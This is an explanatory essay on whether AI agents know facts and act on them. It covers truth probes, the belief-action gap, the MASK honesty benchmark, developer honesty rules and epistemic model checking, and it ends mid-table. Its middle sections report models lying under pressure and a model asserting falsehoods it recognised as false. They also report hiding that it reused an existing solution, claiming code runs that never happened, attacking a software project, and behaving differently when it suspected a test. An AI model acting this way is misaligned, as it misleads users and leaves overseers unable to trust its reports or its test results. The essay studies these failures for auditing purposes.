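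Researchers trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on simple sentences about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they scored false sentences above true ones almost every time. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

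This happens because the early layers mostly represent truth in a way that depends on whether the sentence contains a "not". At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that does not flip explained about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and in later layers the second explained more. If an airline probed an early layer and tested the probe only on sentences like "Australians need a visa for Chile", it would get excellent results. But the probe could score "Australians do not need a visa for Chile" as true while the visa requirement was still in force. Testing each statement together with its negation would reveal this error.

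A layer that works for probing one kind of fact may not work for another. Probes could read the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but could read the truth of statements that required counting or arithmetic only in later ones. Rule 1 requires the assistant to know that exactly one reservation fits, which depends on a count, so a probe that works for visas may read the wrong layer for reservations. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the direction that the probe found, and sometimes helped the probe work on other factual tasks. The airline would therefore have to specify both the layer and the instruction.

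### Does a probe work on new questions?

An auditor usually wants to use a probe on questions it was not trained on, and there is some evidence that this can work. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) read the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after a question but before the model wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia predicted whether the answer would be right, on both trivia and other sets of factual questions. But Servedio (2025) argues that many such studies use artificial true and false statements, which limits what they show about text that a model writes itself.

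An ordinary probe trained on answers that a model has written can pick up shortcuts. If short answers are more often right, for instance, the probe may just measure length. To prevent this, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each model-written answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was the right verdict. They balanced the examples so that neither the answer alone nor the added word alone indicated whether the verdict was right.

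The probes were trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on two other sets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA includes many obscure subjects. The table gives the new probe's AUROC first, then an ordinary probe's.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
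| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The new probe did better on unfamiliar questions in five of six cases, so the labelling may well help, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. The probe was a small neural network, which can combine clues. If short answers are more often right, then "True" is more often the right verdict after a short answer, and a probe that detects this combination beats chance without detecting correctness itself. The two kinds of probe also read the activations at different positions, which may account for some of the difference in performance.

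A probe with an AUROC of around 0.7 can also miss most positive cases when few false positives are allowed. Suppose that the scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of the same width. If the airline sets the threshold so that only 5% of negative cases pass, a probe with an AUROC of 0.74 finds about 24% of the positive ones, and a probe with 0.57 finds about 8%. The models in this experiment had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

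Some errors may be undetectable by any probe of this kind. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two classes of false answers in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* Answers in the first class form their own clusters in the activations, so detectors can find them. Activations for the second class largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detectors fail. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is true. An outdated visa rule would presumably fall into the second class, because the model correctly recalls what its training texts stated.

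### What error rates could the airline assume?

None of these experiments tested visa rules, so the airline has to rely on figures for other kinds of facts. For a current leading model that is allowed to reason and to decline to answer, the airline could reasonably start by assuming that 5% to 13% of definite answers are wrong. Direct questions might miss 5% of the well-documented facts that the model has, and three or four times that share of the obscure ones. These miss rates come from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have replaced, so they may be too high for current models. But Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time, as visa rules do. The published error rates for probes on unfamiliar questions are too high for probes alone to support a rule.

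The airline could do better by specifying which facts the model must know and testing it on a random sample of them. If the model makes no errors in n tests, the airline can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below ε once (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 59 tests for an ε of 5% and 299 for 1%. The airline should test countries that require a visa separately from those that don't, because a model that always answers "yes" makes no errors on countries that require one.

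Such a test measures whether "Yes" is true, which is enough for a permission. It doesn't show whether a wrong answer was due to ignorance, which is what matters for a duty. It also requires an up-to-date list of visa rules, and an airline that has a complete list could give it to the assistant. So measured error rates are most useful for facts that nobody has listed, but the airline has to assume that the model is about as accurate on those facts as on the ones tested.

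### Ignorance or a badly chosen question?

To distinguish a model that doesn't know a fact from one that was asked about it badly, researchers could train a model on facts they invented. They would make up several thousand places, each with a visa rule, and make two copies of the model. They would train one copy on ordinary-looking documents in which half of the places require a visa, and the other on the same documents with every rule reversed. The documents would also mention other places without giving a visa rule. The researchers would then know which facts each copy was trained on without having to infer this from its answers.

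They would start with the ordinary question and then try rewordings, lists of options, longer reasoning and the opening of the original document. Finally, they would train each copy to answer visa questions about some of the places and ask about the rest. This teaches the model how to produce such facts without supplying the ones under test. If the ordinary question fails but a later step gets opposite and correct answers from the two copies, the model had the fact but the question did not elicit it. If no step distinguishes the two copies, the training probably left no usable trace of the fact. The places without a rule would show how often the procedure finds knowledge that isn't there.

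Researchers could also run each probe on both copies. A probe that reads what the model has learned should give opposite results for the same sentence, while one that relies on the wording should give the same result twice. Researchers have no reversed copy to compare when they test real facts. If the model failed the first question but succeeded at a later step, that would still show that the first question was at fault, as long as the same procedure rarely produced false successes on the invented places. But if every step failed, the model might still have learned the fact and might reveal it when asked a better question.

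## Do agents act on what they know?

An engineer who writes "if K(x = 0) then add 1 to y" into a knowledge-based program makes the agent's action depend on its knowledge. Nobody writes such a line into a language model. The airline's assistant gets Rule 2 as a sentence in its prompt or as a tendency learned in training, so it could know that Chile requires a visa, have the rule in its prompt and still not mention the visa. With a perfect test of what the assistant knows, an auditor could count these failures, but the rule would still not govern the assistant and travellers would be no better off.

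The same can happen under Rule 1. In Zhao and colleagues' study, some agents could report a second matching record but acted anyway. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in agents that answer questions about scientific papers. An agent may work out that the answer is probably in another section, then repeat the search it has just made. The researchers try to narrow the gap by training small models to write a plan before acting and then follow it.

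We can't tell from examples like these whether an agent acted badly because it lacked knowledge, had the wrong aim, or failed to use what it knew.

### A key, a door and four moves

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these causes in a setting simple enough that they knew the best move at every step. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, wrote out some reasoning, and chose left, right, up or down. Moving into a wall left it in place. The model made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts. For comparison, the researchers also made it choose a move at each step before doing any reasoning.

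They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which read its position, the key and the door from its activations. Together the probes gave a probability q(s) to each of the 142 possible states s. To estimate the model's goals from its moves, they used inverse reinforcement learning, looking for a value g(s) for each state such that the model tended to move towards states with high values.

Write T(s, a) for the state that move a leads to from s, and V(a) for the average of g(T(s, a)) over all states, weighted by q(s). V(a) is then how good the move looks given the model's belief. If the model chooses a, two quantities describe what it loses:

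- **Belief-action gap:** R = max V(a′) − V(a)
- **Value of perfect information:** I = (the average over s of max g(T(s, a′))) − max V(a′)

R is the loss from not choosing the best move given the model's beliefs, and I is the loss from not knowing exactly where it is. Their sum is the expected regret, the total loss compared with choosing the best move when the state is fully known.

Okcu and colleagues construct an example in which the model is unsure which of nine cells it occupies. It moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95. If it could learn its position before choosing, it would get 5.34 on average. It therefore loses 1.48 by acting against its belief (R) and another 1.39 through ignorance (I). An agent with a large I and an R of zero knows little but acts on everything it knows.

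Averaged over all 3,194 decisions, the results were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by more than 40%, yet the belief that probes decoded from the model became more diffuse. In states left out of the probes' training, their best guess was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. A more precise belief about its position therefore does not explain why the model's moves improved. Probe errors do not explain the gap either, since in the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right both before and after reasoning, the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288.

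The size of the gap is harder to trust. The values come from the model's own moves, so a value model that predicted every move would leave almost no gap, and one that fits badly creates a gap by itself. This one predicted 29% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the gap, and part of its fall, may therefore reflect how well the value model fits. The belief may also be diffuse after reasoning because the probes read the last three tokens before the move, when the model may have had little further use for its exact position.

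A control experiment suggests that the activations contained enough information to rank the moves almost perfectly, though the model's choices only partly followed that ranking. In a related grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the best moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45% to 96%. But the researchers extracted this information from the activations, much as someone could work out the prime factors of a number in the cash machine's memory.

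The experimenters also asked the model directly about the grid. They looked closely at three decisions in which it had walked into a wall, and each time it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and each question needed a separate run of the model, which may have brought out information that played no part in the original decision.

### What changes the agent's mind

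Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to see how its decision formed. The probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. It typically settled on a move about halfway through, after changing its preference six times on average.

The model's preferred move seldom changed at the same time as its answers about its surroundings. The experimenters asked six questions throughout, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with an answer changing between right and wrong. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed right. Still, adding the answers to a prediction based on the model's behaviour made such a switch somewhat easier to foresee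 a few sentences ahead.

The reasoning text had much more influence. In one experiment, Okcu and colleagues showed the model a grid followed by reasoning it had written about a different decision. The model gave the move that went with the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the grid shown only 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added one sentence saying that, on a second look, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The model switched every time if the probability of its eventual move was still below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even if it was 0.95 or above. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in fewer than 10% of cases.

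Editing the activations had much less effect. The experimenters edited them at the last dozen tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying a few dimensions from another decision never produced the intended move, while copying the whole state of those tokens produced it 20.8% of the time.

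This result doesn't count heavily against looking for knowledge in internal representations. The experimenters edited a place that showed how firmly the model had decided, and no edit singled out its representation of a wall or of its own position. In the Othello experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited the representation of the board, and the model's moves changed accordingly. Nobody has yet shown whether strengthening gpt-oss-20b's representation of a wall would stop it from walking into the wall.

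An airline's assistant is more likely to act on a fact once the fact is written down, so software could query the model about visas and insert the answer into its reasoning before it replies. But the sentences in the experiment named a move rather than just stating a fact about the grid, so "Chile requires a visa" may be less effective than "Chile requires a visa, so warn the traveller". The method also works for falsehoods, since the added sentence recommended whichever move the model currently ranked second, good or bad.

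### "If you know, say so"

Perhaps the simplest knowledge-based program for an assistant is "if someone asks you something and you know the answer, give it". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do something close to this. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, in settings such as press statements and grant proposals.

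To find out what the model believes, the testers ask about the proposition without the pressure. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, they ask the same direct question three times, for example whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions. They count the model as having a belief only if all the answers are consistent. In about a quarter of the leaderboard's examples, the system prompt supplies the facts, so the testers don't need to ask.

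Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the belief and as honest if it matches. Everything else, including evasive replies and cases with no stable belief, goes into a third category. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with this procedure on 86.4% of them.

Ren and colleagues compared the model's statements with its own beliefs, not with the truth, so a false statement that matches the model's belief does not count as a lie. They also excluded prompts that offered new evidence for the false claim, because these might change the model's belief instead of tempting the model to misstate it.

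The headline score is one minus the share of lies. If B φ means "the model answers φ consistently when not under pressure", the score measures compliance with a permission requirement, □(assert φ → ¬B ¬φ), or "assert something only if you don't believe it is false". The program "if you know, say so" is a duty requirement, □((asked φ ∧ B φ) → assert φ). A model that dodges every awkward question gets a perfect score for the permission and breaks the duty every time. *smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint and asks for the leaderboard to show the share of honest answers.

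The difference between not lying and stating a belief is large. In the original experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 in 63.0%, but no model plainly stated its belief in more than 46%. The best scores reported by Scale Labs, which count responses that aren't lies, have since reached about 96%. Scale Labs also reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If that holds for the top-scoring models too, they state their beliefs in only about 61% to 71% of cases.

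Scores vary widely between developers. Among models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95%, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and Llama 4 Maverick 50%. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, lied more. *smarter models lie less* used later leaderboard data and found that honesty correlated positively with three measures of ability, though one correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. A developer's training goals probably affect honesty more than the model's capability does.

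In Anthropic's own, more recent tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt called for it, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the claim was false, judged the request to be "low-harm" and complied.

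Some of these cases may not be lies. In about a third of Scale Labs' examples, the task is to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to produce disinformation. A model that writes such a text for a user may do harm, but like a speechwriter, it isn't obviously asserting anything. Ren and colleagues rely on the design of each example to show that the model intends to mislead, and do not check the replies for that intention. An airline would learn more from the examples in which the model deals directly with the person it misleads.

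Ren and colleagues also tried to make two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, more honest. Adding a line to the prompt that asked for honesty raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. The researchers also trained small additions to each network that pushed its activations towards those of a model told to be honest. These additions raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Internal changes can therefore affect a model's answers about as much as a prompt does, at least when the changes are learned in training.

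### The honesty rules that developers publish

AI companies already have requirements of this kind for their own models. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists the kinds of honesty that Anthropic assesses under it. Claude should assert only what it believes to be true, express appropriate uncertainty, not create false impressions through framing or omission, and not evade questions with vague answers. The rule about assertion is a permission requirement with belief in place of knowledge. The rule against vagueness is closer to a duty, and it forbids the evasion that the MASK score does not capture.

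OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2026 version makes honesty and transparency one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, human agency and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it held that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This is a looser requirement than "if K φ then say φ", because a model must weigh honesty and transparency against four other values, and an auditor will find breaches harder to identify.

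Neither company can install such a rule the way the bank's engineers would. Anthropic says that after the initial training on text, it trains its models further so that their behaviour matches the values in the constitution. OpenAI is exploring methods for teaching models why its principles matter. But the rule concerns how a model's statements relate to its beliefs, and whoever grades the training examples normally sees only the statements.

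The evidence on compliance is mixed. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims to have finished a task than earlier models did. It did much worse in a test of whether it would tell the user where it had found a solution. The company gave it programming tasks where the solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the existing solution without disclosing this 70.1% of the time. The samples were small, and some other recent Claude models did worse.

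In another case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one of its two strategies had won decisively "in my runs". There were no runs, because the model had no way to run code. Anthropic examined its activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates internal activity into text. At the words making this claim, the tool produced descriptions such as "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". These descriptions suggest that the model knew its claim was false, but they may instead reflect what the conversation implied, since an attentive reader could also have worked out that the runs never happened.

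In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a replay of a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. When asked separately, the model often judged that such an attack would be harmful, but it often attacked anyway.

Agents may also comply better in tests than elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a passage of the constitution in which Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is cheema's main complaint. If a model is more honest when it suspects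 a test, its honesty depends partly on whether it believes it is being audited, and a traveller may get less honest answers than an auditor.

### Did the agent know in the first place?

A sceptic can reply that all these gaps come from ascribing beliefs the agent doesn't have. We say people believe the ice is thin partly because they stay off it. If an agent walks into a wall, perhaps it never believed the wall was there, and its correct answer about the wall was only text. Soysal's account seems to support this reply, because it treats knowing a fact as being able to make one's actions depend on it. So does Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a belief-like representation must influence the output.

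The reply does not work against K, which does not require an agent to use its information. Under K, a lamp switch knows that the lamp is dark even though it does not act on that information. The reply is also weaker than it looks against Soysal, because an agent can have an ability and fail to exercise it, just as a traveller who knows about the visa requirement but forgets to apply still knows about it.

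Taken to its limit, the reply would also make duties pointless. If the assistant counts as knowing about the visa only when it warns the traveller, it can never break Rule 2, as happened when the airline used the assistant's answer to test what it knew. The definition of knowledge can include action, but it must be a different action from the one the rule requires.

This suggests a way to test whether an agent lacks a belief ascribed to it or has the belief but failed to act on it. The two copies of a model that learned opposite visa rules for the same invented places would each serve as the airline's assistant, with and without a sales target that makes warnings unwelcome. Their tasks would include warning travellers, filling in booking forms and drawing up lists of documents. We would then compare in which tasks and conditions the two copies behave differently.

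| Where the copies differ | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Only in their answers to a direct question | The fact does not reach their actions, so it was a mistake to credit them with it for the purposes of Rule 2 |
| In the forms and lists, but not in the warnings | They know the rule for that place and fail to act on it |
| In the warnings too, but only when there is no sales target | They know the rule for that place, and the target overrides their duty to warn |

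Okcu and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question by this standard. They show that the model could report a wall and that a probe could read its state, but not that the model used either piece of information in any of its other choices. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

MASK comes closer because it varies the pressure while keeping the facts fixed. If a model gives one answer consistently and changes it only when it has a reason to mislead, that reason explains the change better than ignorance does. As a further check, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after it had replied under pressure and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classed as honest or as lies. This check is not very independent of the benchmark, because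 the follow-up is close to asking the original question again without the pressure. Evidence that the model relied on the same belief in a different task would be stronger.

Of these cases, Mythos 5.1 and the moon landing provides the strongest evidence that a model can act against what it knows. The model's reasoning states that the claim is false just before the model makes it, in the same context, so the evidence doesn't depend on assuming that a separate query reached the same knowledge. The reasoning also includes the grounds for making the claim anyway. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the behaviour, which appeared when the system prompt asked for such claims.

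The remedy depends on why the airline's assistant didn't mention the visa requirement. If it never had the requirement in a form it could act on, the airline should add the requirement to the assistant's context. If it had the requirement and withheld it to make a sale, adding it again will do little, and the airline should change the assistant's target.

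## Can a knowledge-conditioned requirement be checked?

Suppose a regulator asks the airline to show that its assistant obeys both rules. The airline could try to prove that no possible run breaks them, test the assistant on a sample of cases, or hand over its logs. Each method gives a clearer answer for Rule 1 than for Rule 2.

### How a model checker evaluates K

A model checker is a program that determines, from a description of a system, whether every run of the system satisfies a given requirement. Most model checkers cannot handle the knowledge operator K, but several can. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) explains how these work on systems with finitely many states. The checker finds the states in which an agent knows φ in three steps.

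1. Find every reachable state in which φ is false.
2. Add every state in which the agent has the same local state as in one of those.
3. Return all the states that remain.

A small model of the airline's search has four states.

| State | Reservations that fit | Has the assistant searched? |
|---|---|---|
| A | one | no |
| B | two | no |
| C | one | yes |
| D | two | yes |

"Exactly one reservation fits" is false in B and D. The checker adds A to these states because the assistant has the same local state in A as in B before the search. If the tool lists every match, the search results in C and D differ, so the checker doesn't add C, and the assistant knows in C that exactly one reservation fits. If the tool returns only the first match, C and D look the same to the assistant, so the checker adds C too, and the assistant doesn't know in any state that exactly one reservation fits.

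A single bad run can refute an ordinary requirement, but refuting the claim that an agent knows φ takes two runs, the one in question and another in which the agent has the same local state but φ is false. Lomuscio and Penczek describe a method that searches for the second run directly. It encodes a path of limited length as a logical formula, adds the conditions that φ is false somewhere on the path and that the agent's local state there matches, and uses a solver to check whether the formula can be true. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) points out that a single matching run settles what one agent knows, whereas common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) involves an infinite chain.

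To show that the assistant broke Rule 1, the checker therefore needs the run in which the assistant cancelled and a run with the same local state in which two reservations fit. A breach of Rule 2 is harder to show. The checker has to find a run in which the assistant is silent and then establish that the assistant knew about the visa, which means that every run with the same local state has the visa requirement. A pair of runs can't establish this, so the checker has to cover all the runs with that local state.

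This can take a lot of computation, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the description. Model checkers reduce this work by storing large sets of states in compressed form. A standard test is the dining cryptographers' protocol, which lets a group at dinner find out whether one of them has paid without learning who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each diner then announces whether the two coins they can see match, and reverses the answer if they paid. An odd number of announced mismatches means a diner paid. Lomuscio and Penczek report that model checkers can verify the protocol for eight or more cryptographers, with about 10³⁶ states.

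The designer also has to decide what an agent remembers. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) distinguishes local states that contain only the current observation, the current observation and the time, or everything the agent has observed so far. The choice matters when an assistant's software drops old messages because the context is full. If the search result is among the dropped messages, a checker that assumes perfect memory will wrongly report that the assistant still knows what it learned from that result.

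Huang and van der Meyden also built a tool that replaces each test for knowledge in a knowledge-based program with an equivalent test on what the agent has observed, a job the engineer usually does. The tool works for programs that have no loops, whose tests concern only the present, and whose agents know the time. For these programs, exactly one such replacement exists, apart from differences that don't affect behaviour.

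Checking becomes computationally hard when agents have perfect memory. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that mention knowledge, past events and time limits, but never switch between agents' knowledge. They proved that checking these requirements is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory a checker needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

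### Programs that test for knowledge

*Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to check programs without going through their states one at a time. The programming language has assignments, choices and tests such as "does the agent know that m = 1?", but no loops. The designer specifies which variables each agent can see.

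The method works backwards. From the property that should hold at the end, it calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start to guarantee the property. It then replaces every K with a statement about the variables that the agent cannot see. If φ describes the possible states and n stands for the hidden variables, K α becomes

∀n (φ → α),

or "α is true for every value of the hidden variables that is possible". The result no longer mentions knowledge, so an SMT solver, a standard tool for deciding whether formulas about numbers and other data can be true, can deal with it.

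For the airline, let m be the number of matching reservations and s the number the search shows. The assistant sees s but not m, so K(m = 1) becomes ∀m (φ → m = 1). If the tool lists every match, φ is "s = m", and the formula is true whenever s is 1. If the tool returns only the first match, φ is "s = 1 and m ≥ 1", and m = 2 is a counterexample. The solver treats m as an arbitrary whole number, so the engineers don't have to assume a maximum number of reservations.

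A test for knowledge can also inform other agents. Anyone who sees a program continue past a test can rule out the states in which it would have stopped, so Belardinelli and colleagues treat each test as a public announcement. They use this to solve the Cheryl's birthday puzzle. Her birthday is one of ten dates: May 15, 16 or 19, June 17 or 18, July 14 or 16, or August 14, 15 or 17. Albert knows only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, because the 19th and the 18th each occur only once, so Bernard would have known the date from either. Bernard says that he now knows, which rules out the 14th. Albert says that now he knows too, so the date must be July 16.

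On the dining cryptographers problem, the method checked three of four properties for 200 diners in less than two seconds each. The fourth property, privacy, requires that a diner who didn't pay learn only whether anyone at the table paid, not who. Checking it took 31 seconds for 50 diners and exceeded the ten-minute limit for 100.

The airline's engineers could describe the search tool and the software around the assistant in such a language, but not the language model, because its choices come from parameters rather than from tests that somebody wrote.

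### What can be proved about neural agents

Researchers have extended model checking to agents that contain neural networks, though so far only small ones. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study agents with memory. At each step, the network takes an observation o and a hidden state h, which is a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. It computes an action a and a new hidden state h′:

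r(o, h) = (a, h′).

The environment may be unpredictable, for example because of wind. The aim is to prove that every possible run satisfies a formula of temporal logic, such as "the pole never tilts by more than ε".

Hosseini and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable for bounded formulas, which concern a fixed number of steps. They assume that the network and the environment are piecewise linear, meaning that every function involved consists of straight-line pieces. A finite set of linear constraints can then describe the steps, and a solver can determine whether any run violates the formula. For unbounded formulas, which contain words such as "always" and "eventually", the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly, although many individual cases are solvable.

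Their fastest method, bound propagation, calculates at each step a range that is sure to contain every value that could occur. If the whole range is safe, so is the agent. But the range can also include values that never occur, so finding unsafe values in it doesn't prove the agent is unsafe. When bound propagation can't show that the agent is safe, they use mixed-integer linear programming, which is exact but slower.

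Two further techniques handle unbounded formulas. The first refutes an "eventually" formula by finding a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and so could repeat forever. The second proves an "always" formula by finding an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the requirement holds in every state in that set, it holds throughout every run.

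Hosseini and colleagues experimented on agents with between 10 and 64 recurrent units. They proved in at most 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, the check exceeded the 10,000-second limit on two of the four versions of the problem. In a moon-landing task with two layers of 32 units, checking the craft's angle after ten steps took about seven to nine minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the best earlier method. In a task with two or four agents, checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The pole and lander tasks involve trigonometric functions, which the researchers replaced with straight-line approximations, so the proofs apply to the approximated tasks.

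Other work uses networks only for perception and leaves the choice of action to ordinary code. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues analysed two aircraft whose collision-warning systems consist of networks with seven hidden layers of 45 units. They asked whether one pilot has a strategy that makes both aircraft safe after a given number of steps. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to any number of identical agents by reducing the problem to one with a limited number of agents.

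All these agents have explicit local states, which the definition of K requires, but none of the logics contains K. No published method seems to combine K with neural agents. Even the recent work of Bollig and colleagues assumes a finite automaton. Hosseini and colleagues remark that their formulas could easily mention an agent's hidden state as well as the environment. Such a formula could require that some number in the agent's memory exceed 0.5. It still could not express K, because evaluating K requires comparing all the runs in which the agent has the same memory.

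Language models are far beyond the reach of these methods. A network with two recurrent layers of 32 units has a few thousand parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B has more than ten million times as many. Language models also multiply activations by one another, which straight-line pieces can only approximate. Even a much faster solver would need a formal description of everything a traveller might type.

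One way around this is to prove results about a simplified model. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) does this with a model checker and the proof assistant Lean, using models with about 4,000 reachable states. The proofs are correct but depend on the paper's definitions, and the paper acknowledges that its argument for applying those definitions to real language models is informal.

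### Permissions can do without the K

The missing knowledge operator K may not matter for permissions. The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem applies to agents whose local state determines whether they act. If such an agent acts only when a fact is true, it also acts only when it knows the fact. Hosseini and colleagues' agents meet the theorem's condition, because o and h determine the action a.

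Suppose their tool proved that the lander fires its main engine only while it is descending. The lander's observation and memory would then be enough to show that it is descending whenever it fires the engine, although the formula never mentions knowledge. The formulas describe only the environment, so the designer would have to make the environment record each action and the state in which the agent took it.

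This doesn't work for a duty. Removing the K from Rule 2 makes it stricter, so a proof of the stricter version would also prove Rule 2, but a failed proof would leave the question open. To settle it, a verifier would have to evaluate K, which causes two difficulties for the methods above.

The solvers search for one run that violates the requirement. For a duty, they would have to find a state in which the agent does nothing even though the fact is true in every reachable state with the same observation and memory. Problems of the form "there is one such that for all others" are usually much harder than those of the form "there is one".

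The other difficulty comes from bound propagation, which saves time by including runs that never occur. This is safe for ordinary requirements and for permissions, because if every run in the larger system complies, the real ones do too. But extra runs can only reduce what an agent knows. If the verifier adds an impossible run in which Chile requires no visa, the assistant no longer knows about the visa in the larger system, so its silence complies with Rule 2. The verifier could then certify an assistant that breaks the rule in the real system.

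### Testing a rule about what the model knows

Testing treats the network as a black box, so it works for models of any size. The calculation that bounds a model's error rate after a run of correct answers also bounds its breach rate. A tester who sees no breach in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials.

Under Rule 1, n is the number of trials in which the assistant cancelled something, and the tester can count them. Under Rule 2, only the trials in which the assistant knew about a visa requirement count. If it knew in 600 of 1,000 trials and no breach occurred, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. If it never knew, it could not have broken the rule, and the test provides no evidence about what it would do with the knowledge. The tester therefore can't state the limit until someone finds out how often the assistant knew.

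The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. Fifty conversations about Chile are not fifty independent trials if the model makes the same mistake in all of them. Tests are weaker evidence about real use when the model suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in Anthropic's audit conversations.

### An imperfect query

The tester has to use a query or a probe to decide whether the assistant knew, and both are sometimes wrong. Suppose the airline tests 1,000 cases in which the destination requires a visa. The assistant knows this in 600 cases and fails to warn in 30 of them, so the true breach rate is 5%. It doesn't know in the other 400, and gives no warning in 360 of those. The query returns "Yes" in 90% of cases when the assistant knows and 10% when it doesn't, whether or not the assistant gave a warning.

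| | Cases | No warning | Query returns "Yes" | "Yes" and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
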